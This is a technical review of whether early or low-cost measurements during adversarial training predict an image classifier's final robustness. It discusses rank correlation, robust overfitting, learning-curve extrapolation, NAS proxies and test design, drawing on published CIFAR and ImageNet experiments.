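
Kendall's rank correlation, τ, measures the quality of a ranking. It compares every pair of runs. A pair is concordant if the run that was ahead early is still ahead at the end, and discordant if the two have changed places. With $C$ concordant pairs, $D$ discordant pairs and no ties:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The result is 1 if the order stays the same, −1 if it reverses completely, and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The following example uses four invented runs.

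| Run | Robust accuracy at epoch 20 | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 44% |
| B | 35% | 46% |
| C | 33% | 41% |
| D | 30% | 42% |

A and B change places, and so do C and D. The other four pairs keep their order, so τ = (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. A researcher who continued only the run that was leading at epoch 20 would choose A, which finishes two points below B.

If the researcher uses the accuracy at epoch 20 as the forecast, the mean absolute error is 9.25 points. Adding the average rise of 9.25 points to every forecast reduces the error to 2.25 points but doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so τ stays the same. In practice, the researcher would have to estimate the average rise from other runs.

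A natural way to judge a choice of checkpoint is to measure how much less robust it is than the best one. Choosing well is fairly easy once a run has finished, as Rice and colleagues showed in 2020 using held-out images. It is harder to tell during training whether the best checkpoint has already passed. When they raised the learning rate until epoch 80 of 200 and then lowered it, robust accuracy improved and then stalled in both phases. The best checkpoint came near the end of the second phase, so a rule that stopped training at the first stall would have missed it.

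The best epoch for one training set may also be far too early for another. When Wang and colleagues added generated images to the training data in 2023, the best epoch came much later.

### When the ranking reverses

Plain PGD training and TRADES changed places in the 2020 experiments of Rice and colleagues. Their robust errors on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were:

| Training method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
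|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 44.1% | 50.6% |

By their description, the architectures match. Both runs used a WideResNet-28-10 and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150.

The ranking still reverses if we use the 45.0% that Rice and colleagues measured for the best TRADES checkpoint under their own attack, although the attacks in this comparison are less closely matched. PGD training then leads TRADES by 1.8 points at the best checkpoint and trails it by 0.8 points at the end of training.

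Another seed could remove a difference of 0.8 points between single runs. The final errors varied by ±0.41 points for PGD and ±0.31 points for TRADES over the last five epochs. The result is therefore weak evidence that TRADES ends up more robust, but it shows that a lead of one or two points soon after the first learning-rate cut can disappear.

A slightly larger sample comes from the five remedies for robust overfitting in the same 2020 paper: two weight penalties, cutout, mixup and extra machine-labelled images. Ranking them by best-checkpoint error and by final error gives the same order for seven or eight of the ten pairs (τ = 0.4 or 0.6), depending on which of two reported final errors for the ℓ2 penalty is correct. Training with extra images had the lowest best-checkpoint error, by about six points, and the lowest average final error. The ℓ2 penalty, cutout and mixup were within 0.4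 points of one another at their best checkpoints, and their order changed by the end of training.

These comparisons make early measurement look more predictive than it would be in practice, because researchers can identify the best checkpoint only after the run ends. A researcher who measured at a fixed early epoch would also have to account for differences in timing.

When training methods differ, even a large early lead in robustness can disappear. Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained one WideResNet with attacks from the start and another with attacks introduced later. At epoch 50, the second had almost no robust accuracy, but it finished with slightly more than the first. A sudden collapse in robustness during single-step training can also reverse an early ranking, as can the late rises in robustness reported for some networks trained on clean images.

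### Extrapolating a learning curve

Learning-curve extrapolation uses the first part of a training curve to predict the rest. The simplest version assumes that performance stays at its last measured value. *Efficient Evaluation Methods for Neural Architecture Search* (2023) writes this as $\hat{p}_t = p_l$, where $p_l$ is the performance at the last measured epoch $l$ and $\hat{p}_t$ is the forecast for the final epoch $t$.

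More elaborate methods learn from other runs. *Learning to Rank Learning Curves* (2020) compares partial curves and uses curves from other datasets, so it needs fewer examples from the task at hand. In *Architecture-Aware Learning Curve Extrapolation via Graph Ordinary Differential Equation*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2024) also give their model a description of each network's architecture. They report uncertainty estimates and better predictions than earlier methods for both dense and convolutional networks.

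These methods predict ordinary performance, but robust accuracy is harder to extrapolate. A curve fitted to the first 90 epochs of a run like Rice and colleagues' would show neither the jump at the first learning-rate cut nor the decline after it. Its forecast could still be close to the final value if the jump and decline cancelled out, so a small error at the last epoch doesn't prove that the method predicted the curve's shape. Giving the method the planned learning-rate schedule would at least let it account for the jump.

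Robustness can decline by fairly similar amounts across similar runs. In the 2020 ℓ∞ experiments at 8/255, robust error rose by 6.6 to 8.2 points after the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Predicting that the final robust error will equal the best one gives a mean absolute error of 7.2 points. Adding the average rise on the other two datasets to each prediction reduces this to 1.0 point.

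Three runs are too few to establish such a rule. It would not apply to ℓ2 attacks, where the rises were smaller and less even, or to training with enough extra images to prevent the decline.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fits a curve to the error, under a 20-step PGD attack, of adversarially trained networks of different sizes, and reports that the curve accurately predicts the error of larger ones. This extrapolation is across network size, so it doesn't show whether a network's robustness early in training predicts its final robustness.

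Other researchers have looked for a property of the network that indicates how robust it will be on new images. Xu and Zhang, citing 2023 work by Kim and colleagues, note that no single measure has proved reliable in every setting.

### Short runs and cheap attacks

Three studies come closest to directly testing whether early or low-compute measurements predict final robustness. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) looked for ways to choose training settings with less computation (*Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) used brief fine-tuning to search for robust architectures (*When NAS Meets Robustness*). Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023) tried to predict robustness mostly from properties of untrained networks (*An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*).

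| Purpose | Networks | Early or cheap measurement | Final measurement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing settings | 19,208 configurations | training with 1, 5 or 10 attack steps | training with 20 attack steps | correlation from 53% to above 95% |
| Searching architectures | 1,000 architectures | PGD after 3 epochs of fine-tuning | 100-step PGD after 200 epochs, selected networks only | no correlation given |
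| Scoring untrained networks | 6,466 architectures | 15 scores, mostly before training | four attacks at 1/255 after 200 clean epochs | R² from 0.65 to 0.88 |

#### Choosing training settings

Mendes and colleagues varied settings such as the learning rate, momentum, batch size and share of attacked images. They used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 on SVHN and a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Training lasted 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs.

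Their 2023 paper reports how error after training with attacks that need less compute correlates with error after training on 20-step PGD. On ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, the correlation was above 95% for all of these attacks. On the other two datasets, it was always above 80% for five and ten steps but as low as 53% for single-step training. The single-step correlations were weakest for error on attacked images at larger perturbation limits. Single-step training can collapse at those limits, so using it to choose settings may rule out some that would work well with 20 steps.

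The evidence on short runs comes from how quickly automatic tuning methods found good settings. One such method, HyperBand, trains models with many settings briefly, then trains the best ones for longer. For example, it could test 16 settings for one epoch each, the best four for four epochs each, and the best of those for 16. That takes 48 epochs even if every stage restarts training from scratch, compared with 256 for training all 16 settings for 16 epochs.

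Mendes and colleagues extended another method, taKG, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next setting and budget. Their version could reduce the numbers of both epochs and attack steps. On SVHN at 8/255, it reached each competing method's final result sooner than that method did. It was 5.4 times faster than a method that used only full runs, 3.7 times faster than HyperBand, and 2.1 times faster than taKG with short runs alone. With taKG, reducing only the epochs worked better than reducing only the attack steps.

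These speed-ups suggest that short runs provide useful information about longer ones. However, the target was the average of clean error and error on attacked images, so short runs may have helped mainly by predicting clean error. The paper also does not name the attack used to measure final robustness.

Mendes and colleagues trained for at most 16 epochs. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, the best checkpoint came after epoch 100, so a measurement at epoch 16 would count as early. The results from Mendes and colleagues therefore cannot show whether an early ranking holds after robustness declines late in training.

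A short run also differs from an early checkpoint of a long run, because many of the configurations began with clean images and switched to attacks later. If the last 30% of epochs use attacks, a 16-epoch run has about 11 clean epochs followed by five attacked ones. Its checkpoint at epoch 4 comes before any attacks, whereas a separate four-epoch run with the same settings includes about one attacked epoch.

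Final robustness depends heavily on the settings used in the attacked phase. For the same clean phase, changing those settings lowered the final error on attacked images by up to 43%. The runs with the largest improvements used lower learning rates and smaller batches in the attacked phase. Measurements taken during the clean phase could not have predicted these differences, because the runs were identical until the attacked phase began, apart from random variation.

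Mendes and colleagues don't report Kendall's τ between error after four epochs and error after 16. Anyone could calculate it from their published data, which include clean and adversarial error for each training budget.

#### Three epochs of fine-tuning

In 2019, Guo and colleagues used a supernet, a large network that contains every candidate architecture. They trained it once on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD attacks, switching randomly between candidates. They then sampled 1,000 architectures with weights inherited from the supernet, fine-tuned each for three epochs on attacked images, and measured robust accuracy under PGD. The average was 50.3%, but many architectures were far below it.

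This approach assumes that brief fine-tuning ranks the architectures in nearly the same order as full training would. Guo and colleagues took this assumption from earlier work, which had found that it held for clean accuracy. They did not train the 1,000 architectures from scratch, so they could not calculate a rank correlation for robustness.

Guo and colleagues trained selected architectures for 200 epochs. Under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255, the best moderate-sized architecture reached 52.57% robust accuracy, compared with 46.90% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 47.46% for DenseNet-121, a network with many connections between layers. The search therefore found good architectures, but their accuracy could also come from a well-chosen set of candidates, because the researchers had already excluded architectures that were sparsely connected or whose internal features changed too much under attack.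 Training some low-ranked candidates in full would show how much the three-epoch measurement contributed.

The three epochs came after the long training of the supernet, so even a high correlation would not mean that measurements at epoch 3 of an ordinary run predict final robustness.

In the same study, Guo and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the connections of the 300 most robust and the 300 least robust architectures. It separated the two groups with 98.7% accuracy. This result describes how the connections differ between the groups but does not test whether they predict robustness in other architectures, because the researchers measured accuracy on the same 600 architectures they had used for fitting. They also left out the 400 in the middle, which would have been the hardest to classify.

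### Scores from untrained networks

Zero-cost proxies are scores that take seconds to compute and need no training. For example, *jacov* measures how differently an untrained network responds to small changes to different images, and *snip* estimates how much the loss would change if individual weights were removed. Counts of weights or calculations also serve as proxies.

Lukasik and colleagues tested 15 such scores in 2023 on the 6,466 distinct architectures of NAS-Bench-201, a standard collection of small convolutional networks. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 80% of the architectures and tested it on the rest. They measured its success with R²:

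$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average final accuracy of the test architectures. A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. A negative value means that the forecasts are worse than the average. The results for CIFAR-10, with attacks at 1/255, were:

| Final accuracy to predict | All 15 scores | Most important score alone |
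|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| FGSM | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0.65 | −0.31 |
| Adaptive PGD, 100 steps | 0.66 | 0.002 |
| Square Attack | 0.75 | 0.16 |

A single score predicted clean accuracy fairly well but not robust accuracy under PGD. The negative R² for PGD doesn't prove that the score is uninformative, since a forest can also perform badly by fitting noise in its training data. The order of difficulty changed on a reduced version of ImageNet, where all scores together gave an R² of 0.84 for PGD but only 0.65 for FGSM.

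A joint R² for clean and robust accuracy can make the scores seem better at predicting robustness than they are. On CIFAR-10, the joint R² was 0.81, the average of 0.97 for clean accuracy and 0.65 for accuracy under PGD.

The scores take little computation, but training the forest to combine them required about 5,170 fully trained and attacked networks. The random split also made the task easier. Each architecture in NAS-Bench-201 has six connections with five options for each, so it can have up to 24 neighbours that differ in only one operation. At an 80% split, most of these neighbours are likely to be in the training set. Predicting the robustness of an unfamiliar kind of network would be harder. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, warns that zero-cost proxies may be unreliable, especially in larger collections of architectures.

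The robustness data came from *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023), in which Jung, Lukasik and Keuper attacked all 6,466 networks after 200 epochs of standard training. Average robust accuracy ranged from 20% to 41% among networks with the same number of weights, so size alone is a poor predictor of robustness.

Jung and colleagues also calculated, for both untrained and trained networks, how sensitive the outputs were to pixel changes and how sharply the loss curved. Both measures agreed well with the robustness ranking at small perturbation limits but not at larger ones. Only the measurements on untrained networks can count as early predictions, because those on trained networks describe the same finished network that the attack tests.

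### Clean accuracy as a rival predictor

An early robustness measurement could appear useful only because accurate networks also tend to be robust. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide strong evidence for this link in *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*. They trained the same 6,466 architectures on seven-step PGD attacks at 8/255 for 50 epochs, using three seeds and three datasets, and named the collection NAS-RobBench-201.

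On CIFAR-10, final clean accuracy and final robust accuracy under 20-step PGD had a Spearman correlation of 0.985. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks, and like Kendall's τ, it equals 1 when the orders are identical. Wu and colleagues attacked the networks only after training, so this result is not evidence that early measurements predict final robustness. But because the correlation is so high, a predictor of robustness has to be compared with clean accuracy.

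In Jung and colleagues' collection, an architecture's clean accuracy after standard training had a correlation of 0.970 with its robust accuracy after adversarial training. A researcher could therefore train these architectures on clean images and get a rough ranking of their robustness without running any attacks.

Clean accuracy was much less correlated with the clean-trained networks' own accuracy under PGD at 8/255 (0.322). Networks trained on clean images usually have almost no robust accuracy at this limit, so the differences between them may be largely noise. Under FGSM at the same limit, the correlation was 0.891.

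A high correlation can also come from a wide spread between good and bad architectures. Suppose an early measurement equals the final accuracy plus random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If final accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation is 0.98. If the researcher considers only good networks, whose final accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the measurement is just as precise. Wu and colleagues also found that the clean and robust rankings agreed less well among the best architectures.

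Using robustness to choose among these architectures helped little. In one experiment, a search method could look up the final accuracy of 150 architectures. Local search, which repeatedly tests small changes to a good architecture, found networks with an average robust accuracy of 47.8% when guided by clean accuracy and 48.1% when guided by accuracy under PGD. Random search guided by clean accuracy reached 47.0%, and the best architecture in the collection reached 48.2%. Knowing final robust accuracy therefore improved local search by only 0.3 percentage points in this collection, and an early estimate could hardly add more.

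### How to test a predictor

None of these studies attacks a large set of clean-trained networks early in training and again at the end to compare the results. The studies that follow standard training from epoch to epoch, such as those by Mickisch and colleagues and by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, cover too few networks to show whether the most robust networks at epoch 10 are still the most robust at epoch 200.

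A sound test needs many runs. If early and final rankings are unrelated, τ still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of:

$$\text{SD}(\tau) = \sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

If an early measurement is unrelated to final robustness, Kendall's rank correlation between them has a standard deviation of 0.49 for four runs, 0.25 for ten and 0.07 for 100. A correlation of 0.33 could easily arise by chance with four runs, but it would be strong evidence of a relationship with 100 independent runs. The runs should include networks of similar final robustness, since separating working networks from failed ones is too easy a test.

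Each configuration also needs several seeds, since early accuracy can vary far more between seeds than final accuracy, as it did in Coakley and Gundersen's ResNet20 runs. All seeds of a configuration should be kept together, either in the data used to build the predictor or in the held-out data, because otherwise the predictor can reproduce a configuration's final result from its other seeds.

The attacks should follow the same rules as for a single curve, with fixed settings, fresh attacks at every checkpoint and checks for gradient masking. PGD would be adequate for the early measurements and AutoAttack for the final one. For standard training, suitable perturbation limits would be 0.5/255, 1/255 and 2/255.

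The researcher should choose which early epochs to measure before seeing the final results, including at least one before the first learning-rate cut and one after it. Final robustness should be measured at both the last checkpoint and the one selected using held-out images, because the better method can depend on which checkpoint is used, as it does for PGD training and TRADES.

The most important comparison is with a predictor that uses clean accuracy alone. If $c_i$ is the clean accuracy of run $i$ at the early epoch and $r_i$ its robust accuracy at the same point, the two forecasts could be:

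$$\hat{y}_i = a_0 + a_1 c_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{y}_i = b_0 + b_1 c_i + b_2 r_i$$

The researcher fits the constants on one set of runs and compares the two forecasts' mean absolute errors and τ values on the held-out set. If the second forecast is no better, the early attack adds no predictive information beyond the clean accuracy already recorded during training. An even simpler baseline is to always predict the average final accuracy. Holding out an entire architecture family or dataset would show whether the predictor works beyond the networks used to build it.

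Many research groups have enough compute to run this test. NAS-RobBench-201 took about 107,000 GPU-hours for roughly 58,000 networks, or 1.8 hours per network for 50 epochs of adversarial training and the final attacks. At that rate, 100 architectures with three seeds would take about 550 GPU-hours, or about 2,200 for 200 epochs, plus time to attack the early checkpoints. Standard training would take less. However, these networks are small, and the same test with WideResNets would take far more compute.
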